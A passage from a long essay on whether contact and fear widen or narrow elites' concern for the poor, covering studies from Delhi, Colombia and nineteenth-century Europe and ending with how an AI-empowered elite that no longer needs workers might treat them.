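Mousa also gave every player a voucher for a restaurant in Muslim-majority Mosul, a 40-minute drive away, and invited everyone to a mixed dinner with dancing. Players from mixed teams were not detectably more likely to use the voucher or come to the dinner, and they were no more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbours. They became more likely to think that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions were arbitrary, but this belief did not noticeably change how they treated strangers.

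A trip to Mosul took more time, money and courage than a vote for a fellow player, so a small increase in goodwill might not have been enough to prompt the trip. The Christians also belonged to a recently persecuted minority. Rich people who meet poor ones have less to fear than the Christians did, so their goodwill might spread further.

### Poor children in Delhi's elite schools

Rich and poor children in Delhi usually attend different schools. Most of the city's elite private schools lease their land cheaply from the state on the condition that they serve poorer families, but nobody enforced this until 2007. A court then prompted the government to order 395 private schools to reserve 20% of their places for children from households earning less than about $2,000 a year. The schools could not charge these children fees or teach them in separate classes.

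*Familiarity Does Not Breed Contempt* (Rao, 2019) used this order to study economic integration among 2,362 pupils at 17 elite schools. None of the experiments that Paluck and colleagues reviewed had tested this kind of integration. The order applied only to new pupils, who nearly all started in preschool, so at most schools the younger children had poor classmates and the older ones did not. A few schools were exempt because they stood on other land. Rao could compare the gap between younger and older children at integrated schools with the gap at exempt schools. To use invented numbers, if younger children volunteered more than older ones by 15 percentage points at integrated schools and by 5 points at exempt schools, Rao would attribute the extra 10 points to having poor classmates, because age alone could not explain them.

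Having poor classmates increased the share of rich children who gave up weekend afternoons to raise money for a charity by 13 percentage points, from a base of 24%. They also gave 44% more to an anonymous poor child at another school when dividing money in a dictator game. They gave 24% more to an anonymous rich child too, often by splitting the money equally. Poor classmates therefore seem to have made them fairer in general, rather than only more sympathetic to the poor.

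Rao also had rich children choose between a faster poor child and a slower rich one as a team-mate for a relay race. A child who cared only about winning would always pick the poor one. The table shows how often the rich children picked the slower team-mate.

| Prize for winning the race | Children without poor classmates | Children with poor classmates |
|---|---|---|
| 50 rupees (about $1) | 37.6% | 19.4% |
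| 200 rupees | 23.9% | 11.4% |
| 500 rupees (about $10) | 6.4% | 6.7% |

With a month's pocket money at stake, hardly any of the rich children discriminated, whether or not they had poor classmates. Self-interest was enough to make them choose a poor child who was very useful to them. Having poor classmates made a difference when the rich children had less to gain from choosing a poor child.

Teachers might have changed their lessons when poor pupils arrived, so Rao also looked at who worked with whom. Some schools formed study groups alphabetically by first name. At these schools, about 90% of rich children whose names came next to a poor child's on the class list had a poor study partner, compared with about 40% of other rich children. Having a poor partner explained 70% of the increase in rich children's willingness to attend a play date with poor children from another school, and 38%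 of the increase in their generosity towards the poor, so working together evidently had an effect beyond that of sharing a classroom.

The effects on rich children's schoolwork were small. Their English scores fell by about 0.17 standard deviations, a marginally significant result, while their Hindi and maths scores did not change. The children swore more but were no more disruptive.

This is the best evidence in this section that contact can widen concern across class. The children in the dictator game gave money to strangers who could neither help nor harm them, so neither fear nor usefulness explains their generosity. But they were roughly seven to eleven years old, and Rao could not observe how they would vote, hire or marry as adults. Their greater openness to poor children also apparently did not spread to their parents, who had the money and the votes. Parents vetoed about 40% of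 the play dates their children had agreed to, at similar rates whether or not the children had poor classmates.

### Scholarship students in Colombia

A Colombian financial aid programme, Ser Pilo Paga, sharply increased the number of low-income students at elite universities. In *The Impact of Diversity on Perceptions of Income Distribution*, Londoño-Vélez (2022) surveyed high-income students at one of these universities. She compared those who entered before and after the increase, and those whose subjects attracted more or fewer of the new students. According to her 2020 draft, *The Impact of Diversity on Distributive Perceptions and Preferences for Redistribution*, the aid did not alter the admissions process, which makes it easier to attribute any change in the high-income students' views to their new classmates.

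High-income students with more low-income peers had more varied social networks, judged the country's income distribution more accurately, and were more supportive of progressive redistribution. This goes further than the Delhi study, because these students supported a policy that might cost them or their families money. However, they only stated their support in a survey and did not have to give up any money.

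Galeano-Salgado and Álvarez-Rivadulla reached similar conclusions in *Cross-class interactions and subjective inequality* (2025), using survey data and 61 long interviews at an elite Colombian university. They found that mixing made both richer and poorer students perceive inequality more accurately and favour redistribution more. Poorer students may learn as much from this contact as richer students do, for example when one hears about a classmate's ski holiday and the classmate hears about her three-hour bus journey.

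Londoño-Vélez thinks her results arose mainly because rich students became more concerned about unequal opportunity. This would make sense, since the poor students they met had won places at the same university, so money rather than ability had plainly held them back. The rich students might not feel the same about poor people who had shown no special talent. The belief that talented people deserve a chance would also help the poor less if machines had made most human talent unnecessary.

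### A poor person on the pavement

The political scientist Melissa Sands found the opposite effect in a field experiment published in 2017. Canvassers in affluent public places asked passers-by to sign a petition for a "millionaire's tax", while an actor who looked either poor or well-off stood nearby. The passers-by didn't know the actor was part of an experiment. Across 2,591 approaches, people were less willing to sign the petition when the actor looked poor.

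Sands also had canvassers offer a petition about plastic bags, to check whether the sight of poverty simply made people hurry past and reluctant to sign anything. We can't tell from the experiment what people were thinking. They may have felt uneasy, blamed the man for his poverty, or doubted that a tax would help him. The effect also varied with the actor's race and with the race and gender of the passer-by.

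Mousa lists Sands's experiment among several in which exposure to an outgroup without conversation worsened prejudice. But Sands measured support for a tax, which people can oppose without disliking the poor. Ryan Enos tested prejudice more directly by arranging for Spanish speakers to wait at commuter train stations. According to Paluck and colleagues, prejudice increased among non-Hispanic passengers who saw and heard the Spanish speakers but did not interact with them.

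These results are compatible with the ones from Delhi. A rich child who does sums with a poor classmate for months, with the same teacher and the same task, learns that the classmate is funny or good at drawing. Someone who passes a poor stranger in the street has only a few seconds to react and learns only that the stranger is poor, the fact that sets them apart. The encounter meets none of Allport's conditions, and it may even work as a threat cue if the passer-by associates poverty with crime or disease.

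But the studies also differ in that Sands studied adults and a tax, while Rao studied children and small sums of money. To isolate the effect of equal-status contact, researchers would have to randomly assign similar adults to glimpse poor people, work with them, or do neither, and then measure support for the same policy months later.

If brief exposure to poverty makes rich people less generous, separation might not be entirely bad for the poor. A millionaire who never sees a homeless person avoids the sight that made Sands's passers-by less willing to sign the petition, but he also never gets to know anyone poor. We don't know which matters more, because Sands measured an effect within minutes, while the friendships in Delhi and Colombia formed over months or years.

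### How isolated are the affluent?

In 2023, Hamed Nilforoshan and colleagues tested whether big cities mix people of different classes, which seems likely because so many people live close together. They used mobile-phone location data on 9.6 million Americans, inferred each person's economic status from the value of their home, and counted an encounter whenever two people were near each other at about the same time. They then measured how closely people's status matched that of the people they encountered.

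By this measure, segregation was 67% higher in the ten largest metropolitan areas than in those with fewer than 100,000 residents. The researchers attribute this to the greater choice in large cities. A small town may have one café that dentists and roofers share, while a big city has enough cafés for each to find one full of people like themselves. Cities were less segregated where hubs such as shopping centres lay between rich and poor neighbourhoods.

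The measure counts people as having met when their phones come close together, even if they never speak. It would count Sands's passer-by and her actor, so a city could score well on it and still have few friendships across class. In 2022 Raj Chetty and colleagues used Facebook data to study such friendships in the United States. They attributed about half of the social distance between richer and poorer people to their belonging to different schools, churches and other groups, and the rest to people's tendency to befriend others of their own class even within the same group.

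Isolation may also affect what affluent people believe. The political scientist Adam Thal argued in 2017 that class isolation distorts affluent Americans' perceptions of how other people live. The Colombian results fit this argument, since meeting poorer students made richer students' perceptions more accurate. But the mistakes could also cause the isolation, if people who think the poor are doing fine feel no need to meet them. Or affluent people may prefer to think the poor are doing fine because it lowers the taxes they believe they should pay.

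### If machines did the serving

Many affluent adults meet poorer people mainly as cleaners, drivers, carers, receptionists and junior colleagues. If AI and robots took over these jobs, much of this contact would presumably end. The studies above did not examine automation, so we can only infer how this would affect the attitudes of the affluent.

Losing contact might matter little where the contact was unequal. White families in the American South employed Black cooks and nannies for generations and often claimed to love them, while supporting laws that kept Black people from voting. A restaurant customer who orders from a screen instead of a waiter probably loses even less.

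Cooperating at work can bring rich and poor people into contact even when they live apart. A surgeon depends on a hospital porter to bring the right patient on time, and over the years may learn that the porter's rent has doubled. A law partner may share an office with a secretary whose son can't find work. These people aren't equals, but they share tasks and have reason to talk, which most of them wouldn't if they only lived in the same segregated city. If machines replaced the porter and the secretary, the surgeon and the partner might know nobody who was struggling.

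Automation could also make poverty more visible if people who lost their jobs lost their homes too. The affluent would then see poor people more often but deal with them less, which the evidence from Delhi and from Sands's experiment suggests is the worst combination. Those who moved into gated communities would avoid seeing them as well.

A society could replace the lost contact on purpose, for instance by mixing its schools. Delhi shows that this can work, at least for children, but the elite schools there admitted poor children because a government that still had power over them made them do it. The schools had ignored the condition in their leases that required this for decades, and some held out for another year after the order, in some cases because they expected the courts to overturn it.

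## When elites feared the poor, did they repress them or include them?

Delhi's elite schools admitted poor children because a government could force them to. A ruling elite has no government above it, but it may fear that the poor will rob it, infect it or overthrow it. In nineteenth-century Europe, such fears led rulers to send in troops and to extend the vote, and some did both within a couple of years.

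### The dangerous classes

In December 1831, shortly after silk weavers in Lyon revolted, the journalist Saint-Marc Girardin wrote that the barbarians threatening French society lived in the suburbs of its own manufacturing cities. Other writers compared the urban poor to the peoples of the colonies. Tomasello (2024) argues in *The Making of the Citizen-Worker* that the elite saw the poor almost as a different race.

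Cholera made the fear worse. It reached Paris in March 1832 and killed 18,402 people in four months. It began in crowded, dirty districts, but it also killed the head of the government, Casimir Périer. Doctors who thought it passed from person to person wanted to isolate the sick, while those who blamed foul air wanted to clean up the slums. Fear of cholera could therefore justify either keeping poor people away or improving their homes. Tomasello argues that the official inquiries that followed helped turn alarm about the poor into a project to integrate them into society as wage workers.

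In 1840 the Paris official Honoré Frégier published a book about the "dangerous classes" of large cities. He thought that poverty combined with vice produced most criminals, but he also proposed ways to improve the people he feared. The historian Louis Chevalier borrowed the phrase for a 1958 history of Paris, which described how migrants poured into a city without enough homes for them and how better-off Parisians came to confuse the labouring poor with criminals. Later historians objected that he relied too much on novelists and frightened officials, whose accounts are good evidence of what the elite feared but not of how dangerous the poor were.

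The equivalent word in London was "residuum". The politician John Bright used it in 1867 for the very poorest, whom he thought it better to leave out as he campaigned to give regularly employed working men the vote. In *Outcast London* (1971), the historian Gareth Stedman Jones describes how fear of these people grew in the 1880s. Middle-class observers believed city life had made casual labourers physically and morally degenerate, and worried that respectable workers would join them in revolt. In February 1886 a crowd of unemployed men smashed windows and looted shops in the West End. Donations to the Lord Mayor's relief fund jumped within days, while some reformers wanted to move the casual poor to labour colonies.

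During the First World War, employers needed almost anyone who could work, and people whom experts had called unemployable found jobs. The demand for their labour improved their reputation more than decades of inquiry into their character had. Stedman Jones takes their employment as proof that irregular work, not bad heredity, had created the residuum.

### Treating poverty as a security problem

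Political scientists use the term securitisation for presenting an issue as a threat serious enough to justify measures people would not normally accept. Officials who ask how to house the families in a squatter camp are treating it as a social question. If they instead ask how to stop its residents from robbing the neighbours, they are treating it as a security question, and are more likely to send police than to build homes.

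*City of Walls* (2000), by the anthropologist Teresa Caldeira, describes this change in São Paulo. In the 1980s and 1990s, residents talked constantly about crime, and their stories often made poor migrants and slum dwellers sound like criminals. Richer residents moved behind walls and hired guards, and so came to know less about the poor. Many people, including poor people, supported police violence and dismissed human rights for prisoners as privileges for bandits. The military police killed 1,470 people in 1992, including 111 prisoners after a riot in one jail.

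In those years Brazil was becoming a democracy. It gave illiterate people the vote in 1985 and adopted a constitution with generous social rights in 1988. Poor Brazilians gained political and social rights while the police were killing many of them and much of the public approved of the killings.

In *Punishing the Poor* (2009), the sociologist Loïc Wacquant argues that the United States cut welfare and used prisons to contain people industry no longer wanted as workers. The number of people in prisons and jails rose from under 400,000 in the mid-1970s to about two million in 2000. Violent crime recorded by police also rose for much of that period, so part of the increase in imprisonment may have been a response to real danger. But imprisonment kept growing after crime began to fall in the 1990s.

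### Why a frightened elite might share power

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that rich rulers gave the vote to people who would then tax them, because the vote is a promise the rich cannot easily break.

In their model, the poor can threaten revolution only now and then, for instance in a depression or after a lost war. The elite can buy them off at such a moment, but everyone knows that the payments will stop once the danger has passed. If the poor have the vote, they can set taxes themselves and keep the payments coming. Let T be what the poor receive this year, F the present value of receiving the same amount in every later year, and q the chance that they can threaten revolution in any given year. Then the two offers are worth:

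payments without the vote = T + q × F

payments with the vote = T + F

If the poor can threaten revolution in only one year out of ten, the elite's promise about the future is worth a tenth of what the vote would secure, so the poor may prefer revolution to the promise.

Surprisingly, the model implies that if the poor are organised enough to threaten revolution almost every year (q close to 1), the elite's promise is nearly as good for them as the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party in Europe, created a welfare state before it became a democracy.

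This model leaves out repression. In a 2006 book, Acemoglu and Robinson add it and argue that elites democratise when repression is costly and the poor don't believe the elites' promises. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an elite has wealth of 100 and the poor will revolt unless the elite acts. The revolt would succeed with probability 0.4, in which case the elite would lose everything. Full repression would cost 30 and concessions 20, and either would prevent the revolt.

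| What the elite does | Calculation | What it can expect to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 − (0.4 × 100) | 60 |
| Full repression | 100 − 30 | 70 |
| Concessions | 100 − 20 | 80 |

Concessions cost the elite least, so it would choose them even if it cared nothing for the poor. But this depends on the poor being strong and repression being expensive. If the revolt had only a 10% chance of success, the elite would expect to keep 90 by doing nothing. If repression cost 10, as it might with automated police, the elite would do better by repressing the poor than by making concessions.

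The poor must also trust the offer. If they took the 20 and revolted anyway, the elite could expect to keep only 0.6 × 80 = 48, less than if it had offered nothing. This is why Acemoglu and Robinson think a lasting transfer of power can succeed where a payment would fail.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that the elite can never take the vote back, but in France it did. Fear of the poor helped to bring about universal male suffrage in the revolution of 1848. According to Dobek (2025), the French elite's sense of distance from workers turned into intense fear that year, especially after a Parisian crowd stormed parliament on 15 May. The army crushed a workers' uprising in Paris in June, and fear of the poor then helped to end universal male suffrage in 1850, when new restrictions took the vote from 2.8 million men.

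### Haystacks and a general election

The best test of the theory comes from England. In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began destroying threshing machines, burning haystacks and extorting money from farmers. The unrest spread across much of the south and became known as the Swing riots, after "Captain Swing", the fictitious name signed on the rioters' threatening letters. The labourers were mainly angry about poverty and unemployment and had no organised plan to reform Parliament.

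Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, used the timing of two general elections, one in the summer of 1830 and the other in the spring of 1831, after the riots had peaked. The 1831 election was effectively a referendum on a bill to extend the vote, which the Whig party supported and nearly all Tories opposed. Aidt and Franck counted how many of 2,818 riots took place within 10 km of each of England's 244 constituencies, then examined whether places with more riots elected more Whigs than their earlier voting would predict.

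Aidt and Franck estimate that each additional riot nearby raised the Whigs' share of a constituency's seats by 0.47 percentage points. The Whigs' average share rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831, and the estimate implies that the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1%. They describe this as about half of the increase, but it is 5.2 of the 13.7 points, or about 38%.

Other methods gave larger estimates. When Aidt and Franck matched constituencies that had seen at least two riots with similar ones that had seen fewer, the riots accounted for about three-quarters of the increase. They also estimated the effect using each constituency's walking time from Sevenoaks, the village where the riots began, because the unrest had spread along the roads. This gave 2.53 points per riot. The method works only if distance from Sevenoaks affected the vote solely through the riots. Sevenoaks is close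 to London, so political news might have spread in the same pattern, although Aidt and Franck controlled for each constituency's connection to the capital.

Two checks make their general conclusion more believable. The riots did not predict how places had voted in 1830, before most of the violence. Riots between 50 and 75 km away also had no clear effect, as we would expect if people were reacting to burning farms they had seen or heard about from neighbours.

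The labourers who caused the alarm gained little from it. The Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6% by giving the vote to better-off householders and tenants, but the labourers still could not vote. Aidt and Franck think voters hoped to satisfy middle-class reformers before those reformers could ally with the rural poor. The Whig government also used troops against the riots, and the courts hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. In 1834 the reformed Parliament made poor relief harsher, aiming to restrict help for able-bodied people to the workhouse.

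Acemoglu and Robinson quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, telling Parliament that nobody was more opposed to universal suffrage than he was, and that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

The Act had other causes besides fear. Aidt and Franck note that the Whig leaders wanted reform before the riots, and that the 1831 election was only one of five hurdles the bill had to clear. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), they examined an earlier hurdle, a House of Commons vote that reformers won by 302 to 301. They also tested whether public opinion and politicians' own interests influenced the vote, and found that peaceful campaigning mattered.

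Evidence from Africa supports the same conclusion as the Swing riots. *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015), a column by Aidt and his co-authors reposted on Naked Capitalism, reports that riots caused by drought raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. But drought can also weaken a government by cutting its revenue, so it may be hard to tell how much of the change the riots caused.

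### Were the poor bystanders?

In *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), the political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue that democracy comes from conflict among people who already have money, rather than mainly from fear of the poor. As industry grows, merchants, manufacturers and professionals become richer but remain shut out of government. They fear that the old elite will tax them heavily or seize their property, so they demand representation.

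Ansell and Samuels support this by separating two kinds of inequality. They find that countries are more likely to become democratic when incomes are unequal, but less likely when a few families own most of the land. They take high income inequality as a sign that new groups are getting rich, and concentrated landownership as a sign that the old elite is still strong. If elites mainly feared redistribution to the poor, high income inequality should make them more reluctant to share power, because poor voters would want to take more from them. Acemoglu and Robinson could reply that inequality also makes revolution more attractive to the poor, so the correlation with income inequality alone isn't enough to choose between the theories.

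The 1832 Act fits Ansell and Samuels's account well, since it gave seats to industrial cities and votes to people with property. The 1867 Act fits less well, because it made working-class voters the majority in every urban constituency. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute that reform largely to an economic downturn and the threat of violence, including riots in Hyde Park in 1866. Others think the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli hoped to win the new voters for his party, though it lost the next election.

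If Ansell and Samuels are right, elites shared power mostly with groups whose wealth made them valuable allies and dangerous rivals. Poor people's anger would then have given them much less leverage than Acemoglu and Robinson suppose. People with neither property nor work would have little bargaining power.

### Contagion, crime and usefulness

The Dutch sociologist Abram de Swaan explained the growth of welfare in similar terms, but included dangers other than revolution. In *In Care of the State* (1988), he argued that elites acted when the troubles of the poor could affect them too. Slums could spread cholera, vagrants could steal, and hungry labourers could riot. The rich also needed poor people as workers and soldiers, so they could gain from making them healthier and better educated.

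Elites who face the same danger may still fail to act together. Suppose a sewer through the slums would protect a whole town from cholera. Each rich household would be safer whether or not it paid, so each would prefer the others to pay, and the town might never build the sewer. De Swaan thought elites overcame this problem by using the state to make everyone contribute. But a rich family with a country house may also be able to escape the disease, which gives it less reason to pay for a sewer in town. Tomasello cites a letter in which the writer Alexis de Tocqueville reported that his mother had decided to leave Paris after five people died at the corner of her street.

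De Swaan's cases can't show whether fear alone would have been enough, because the nineteenth-century poor were both threatening and useful. An elite that feared people but didn't need their labor could protect itself by keeping them at a distance.

The sociologist Elisa Reis and the political scientist Mick Moore asked whether modern elites think as de Swaan described. Their book *Elite Perceptions of Poverty and Inequality* (2005) collects studies, based largely on interviews, from Bangladesh, Brazil, Haiti, the Philippines and South Africa. The elites studied had little sense that their own welfare depended on that of the poor. Bangladeshi elites tended to see the poor as deserving and not especially threatening, but felt no urgency about helping them. Brazilian elites worried about crime and considered poverty a serious problem, but held the state responsible and showed little interest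 in giving anything up themselves.

Brazil's elites were afraid but did not become generous, while Bangladesh's elites felt fairly safe and sympathized with the poor but did not do much to help them. One possible reason is that rich people can now buy vaccines, clean water and guards, whereas few people in 1832 could buy safety from cholera. This evidence is limited because it comes from interviews, and powerful people may say what sounds respectable.

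Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward found a closer link between fear of the poor and help for them in the United States. In *Regulating the Poor* (1971), they argued that governments expand relief when the poor become disorderly, then cut it or attach harsher conditions when order returns. The number of families on the main American welfare programme roughly doubled during the 1960s, with most of the growth after 1964, when riots were breaking out in many cities.

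In those years, activists also encouraged eligible families to apply, and lawyers persuaded courts to strike down restrictive rules. The riots led to tougher policing as well, and in 1968 Congress created a large programme of federal grants for local law enforcement. So American politicians, like the Whigs in the 1830s, answered disorder with both concessions and force. If relief does shrink when disorder subsides, then disorder won temporary help without persuading officials that the poor had a lasting claim to it.

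### How fear can narrow concern and widen rights

Buchanan and Powell's theory predicts that a threatened elite will exclude the people it fears, whereas bargaining theory predicts that it may give them rights. The two predictions are compatible because an elite can give people rights without caring about them. A landowner who finds his haystacks on fire may despise farm labourers more than ever and still vote for reform, because he thinks a revolution would be worse for him. His moral circle would have shrunk even though he had helped to enlarge the electorate.

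Frightened elites can also include some groups while repressing others. In 1832, middle-class men gained the vote while courts transported rioting labourers to Australia. In 1867, Bright wanted to divide the working class in a similar way, giving the vote to regular workers but not to the residuum. An elite that isn't strong enough to fight everyone has a reason to win over those who would be the most dangerous leaders of a revolt, because it can then repress the rest more easily.

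Whether a feared group gets concessions depends largely on its power. A group can seem frightening because of its appearance, its habits or newspaper stories about it, but an elite has to bargain with it only if it can do real damage. People who frighten others but cannot hurt them much are therefore in the worst position. São Paulo's prisoners, for example, alarmed the public but had no way to retaliate against the police or the voters for killing them.

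This reconciliation is plausible but largely untested, because the historical studies measure votes and spending, not moral concern. Aidt and Franck have no record of how the voters felt about the labourers. Some may have seen for the first time how poor their neighbours were and felt sorry for them, in which case the riots worked partly by drawing attention to suffering. To test the reconciliation, researchers would need to follow members of the same elite before and after unrest, and record both what they thought of the rioters and which concessions they supported.

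Acemoglu and Robinson make an exception for British women, who gained the vote in stages after the First World War. They attribute this mostly to changing values. Suffragettes had cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations, but they never seriously threatened a revolution, and giving women the vote did little to move money from rich to poor. An elite that feels little threat may therefore still extend rights if it expects to lose little by doing so. Women's usefulness may also have helped, since they had just done much of the country's war work.

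## Would these conditions hold between AI-empowered elites and people whose labour is not needed?

Ruling elites have often felt safe from the people below them, but they have nearly always needed those people's labour. An AI-empowered elite might be the first to rule millions of its compatriots without needing them. There is no close historical parallel, so predictions depend on which explanation of moral concern is right and on whether the elite would feel safe.

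### Most people are still needed

Today's economy is far from this scenario. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, call AI's economic effects so far "disappointing" outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. They think this is probably because companies take time to adopt a new technology and reorganise work around it. They also cite evidence that AI has lowered labour's share of income across European regions, but workers in rich countries still receive more than half of national income.

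The clearest sign of displacement concerns young workers. Research by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to others. Their August 2026 update put the gap at 19% but found no widespread displacement. *Position*, a paper on taxing AI (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), cites the 16% figure as a rise in unemployment in exposed early-career roles. But a fall in employment in some jobs is not the same as a rise in unemployment, because someone whom no software company hires may find work as a teacher.

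Some of the people building AI expect much more. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that Amodei and Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, have said demand for human labour will disappear as AI advances. Both men sell AI, so they have an interest in making it sound powerful.

*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) treats the outcome as less certain. Even if AI could do every task better than people, its owners might save it for the most valuable work and hire people for the rest. Wages could then be high, because an hour of the AI's time would be worth a lot. But if AI and people need the same scarce resources, as when a data centre and a village compete for land and electricity, wages could fall below what people need to live.

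### Four combinations of fear and need

Three accounts of moral concern predict what an elite would do if machines eventually replaced most workers. On Buchanan and Powell's threat account, people can include outsiders when they feel safe and tend to exclude them when they feel threatened. On the mutual-benefit account, people are fair to those they gain from working or trading with. On the bargaining account, elites give people only what those people can extract from them.

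| | Elite needs the people | Elite does not need the people |
|---|---|---|
| Elite feels threatened | Threat account: concern shrinks. Mutual-benefit account: fair treatment. Bargaining account: large concessions. | Threat account: concern shrinks. Mutual-benefit account: no reason to be fair. Bargaining account: concessions only if the people can do real damage and repression is expensive. |
| Elite feels safe | Threat account: concern can grow. Mutual-benefit account: fair treatment. Bargaining account: some concessions, because workers can strike. | Threat account: concern can grow. Mutual-benefit account: no reason to be fair. Bargaining account: nothing. |

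If an elite is safe and needs its people, all three accounts predict that it will treat them fairly well. Elites in rich democracies are mostly in this position, so we can't use the inclusiveness of these countries to determine which account is right.

The accounts differ most in what they predict for an elite that is safe and needs nobody. Under the threat account, such an elite could be generous but wouldn't necessarily be. Under the other two, it has no reason to be generous. Foreign aid and southern Africa's grants are among the closest real cases. In both, people with little leverage got some help, but often not much.

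### When suspicion and neglect become cheap

An elite could become more suspicious of people even if those people became no more threatening. Under the false-alarm formula, suspicion is worthwhile when the probability of a threat exceeds F / (F + M), where F is the loss from forgone cooperation and M is the harm from a missed threat. If the elite no longer needs people's labour, F falls, and suspicion becomes worthwhile at a lower probability of threat.

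Suppose good policing has reduced M to 1 and a worker's cooperation, F, is worth 5. The threshold is 5/6, or about 83%, so an employer should hire almost anyone. If machines take over the work and F falls to 0.1, the threshold drops to 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. The employer would now do better to avoid someone with a 10% chance of causing trouble, even though that person could do no more harm than before.

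Automation might also make the elite safer. If M fell to 0.01, the threshold would rise again, to about 91%. The result therefore depends on whether the elite's need for people falls faster than the harm those people could do to it. But when both are tiny, the elite loses almost nothing whether it trusts people or shuns them, and it may not think about them at all.

The example of an elite facing a revolt changes in a similar way. Originally, an elite with wealth of 100 did best to concede 20. The table shows what it could expect to keep if automated police cut the cost of repression from 30 to 5 and the revolt's chance of success from 40% to 2%. These numbers are also illustrations, not estimates.

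| What the elite does | Original example | Repression costs 5 | Repression costs 5, revolt has a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 60 | 98 |
| Repression | 70 | 95 | 95 |
| Concessions of 20 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

When repression takes few resources, the elite does best to repress people instead of making concessions. When revolt is almost hopeless, it does best to ignore them. But even then it would gain by giving up anything less than 2 to remove the remaining danger, so a selfish elite might still make concessions if they were small enough.

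### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call their version of this worry the "intelligence curse". According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, they named it after the resource curse, the hypothesis that states rich in natural resources tend to do worse on democracy, development and civil liberties. A government that relies on taxing wages gains when children learn to read, because they will earn more as adults, but one that relies on oil revenue gains little from educating them. Drago and Laine think AI could make every industry resemble oil extraction, because anyone with capital could rent AI workers instead of employing people.

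Kulveit and colleagues make the same comparison and argue that redistribution could make the political problem worse. Taxpayers have some power over a government that needs their money. If the government instead hands out income from AI, citizens depend on the government, which can threaten to stop paying them. Kulveit and colleagues also point to South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later. A dictator with AI would have no economic reason to educate people who might later demand a vote.

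David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote that paper, told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview that Western states have treated people well because they needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. Caribbean planters are a counterexample, because they needed the labour of enslaved people and worked them to death anyway. Being needed can still protect people who are hard to replace or free to leave, but AI would make almost everyone replaceable.

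Duvenaud also expects people without jobs to have much more time for politics. He thinks that if 30% or 40% of the population could block roads all day, a government would have to restrict protest or collapse. It would also no longer need to let people move freely, because they would not have to get to work. Here the government cracks down because people without jobs have too much power, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry more that they will have none. These people could be powerful at first and powerless later, if the crackdown gave the government surveillance that made further protests impossible.

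*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of Kulveit and colleagues, doubts that humanity as a whole would lose control if AI systems did what their owners wanted. It argues that people would still own the capital and could tax whatever the AI systems earned. But it accepts that power could pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials, so it offers little reassurance to people who don't expect to be in that group.

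### What oil states do with their money

Countries with similar resource wealth have treated their people very differently. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Irwin and colleagues list Oman among the states where most citizens "live in abject poverty", which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

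Eibl and Hertog (2024), in *From Rents to Welfare*, attribute such differences to fear. They argue that rulers of oil states provide generous welfare to win over the population when subversive movements threaten the whole political system. Their main case is Oman in the 1960s and 1970s, when its rulers faced a left-wing rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar. They also tested the argument on oil-rich and oil-poor countries around the world. One method uses countries without such a threat to estimate how welfare in a threatened country would have developed without it.

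If Eibl and Hertog are right, some oil rulers became generous because they felt threatened, and a secure ruler could have kept more of the money. That fits the bargaining account and gives people less reason to hope that a secure elite would provide for them.

Rulers with oil wealth don't always respond to the threat of revolt by sharing it. As uprisings spread through Arab countries in early 2011, Saudi Arabia announced more than $100 billion of new spending, while Muammar Gaddafi, who also had plenty of oil money, sent his forces against Libyan protesters. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, conclude that sharing a large part of oil wealth can prevent conflict but sharing a small part can trigger it. One possible reason is that a little money helps people organise without giving them much to lose. If this also held for AI wealth, a small allowance might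 make unrest more likely.

Researchers disagree about whether oil causes bad government. Bad government may instead make a country depend on oil, because investors avoid building factories where the courts are corrupt. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that greater reliance on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did help to keep dictators in power after the 1970s, because governments had by then taken much more of the revenue from foreign companies.

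Norway, the usual hopeful example, was a democracy long before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it used the money to build a national fund. Many countries leading in AI are also already democracies. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, so Norway can't show what would happen to people the state no longer needed.

Qatar is a closer parallel in some ways. Its citizens make up little more than a tenth of its population and receive free electricity and well-paid public jobs, while migrants do most of the work and have far fewer rights. The mutual-benefit account has trouble explaining why Qatar's rulers treat people whose labour they hardly need much better than people whose labour they depend on. National loyalty may explain it, or the rulers may want the support of the people best placed to overthrow them. Qatar's gas revenue also makes it easy to support a few hundred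 thousand citizens. An AI-empowered elite would have far more people to support, and might not see them as its own people.

### Can people keep the vote without other leverage?

Goldstein and Salib are much more optimistic about democracies. They point out that the original theory of oil states concerned money from abroad, which only a few citizens helped to collect. If private companies in a country owned its AI, the government would still depend on its own citizens to produce wealth and pay taxes. This is a fair objection, but private ownership would mainly give leverage to the companies' owners, who could threaten to stop production. Other people would share that leverage only if they owned AI too, and Goldstein and Salib think redistribution would help them do so.

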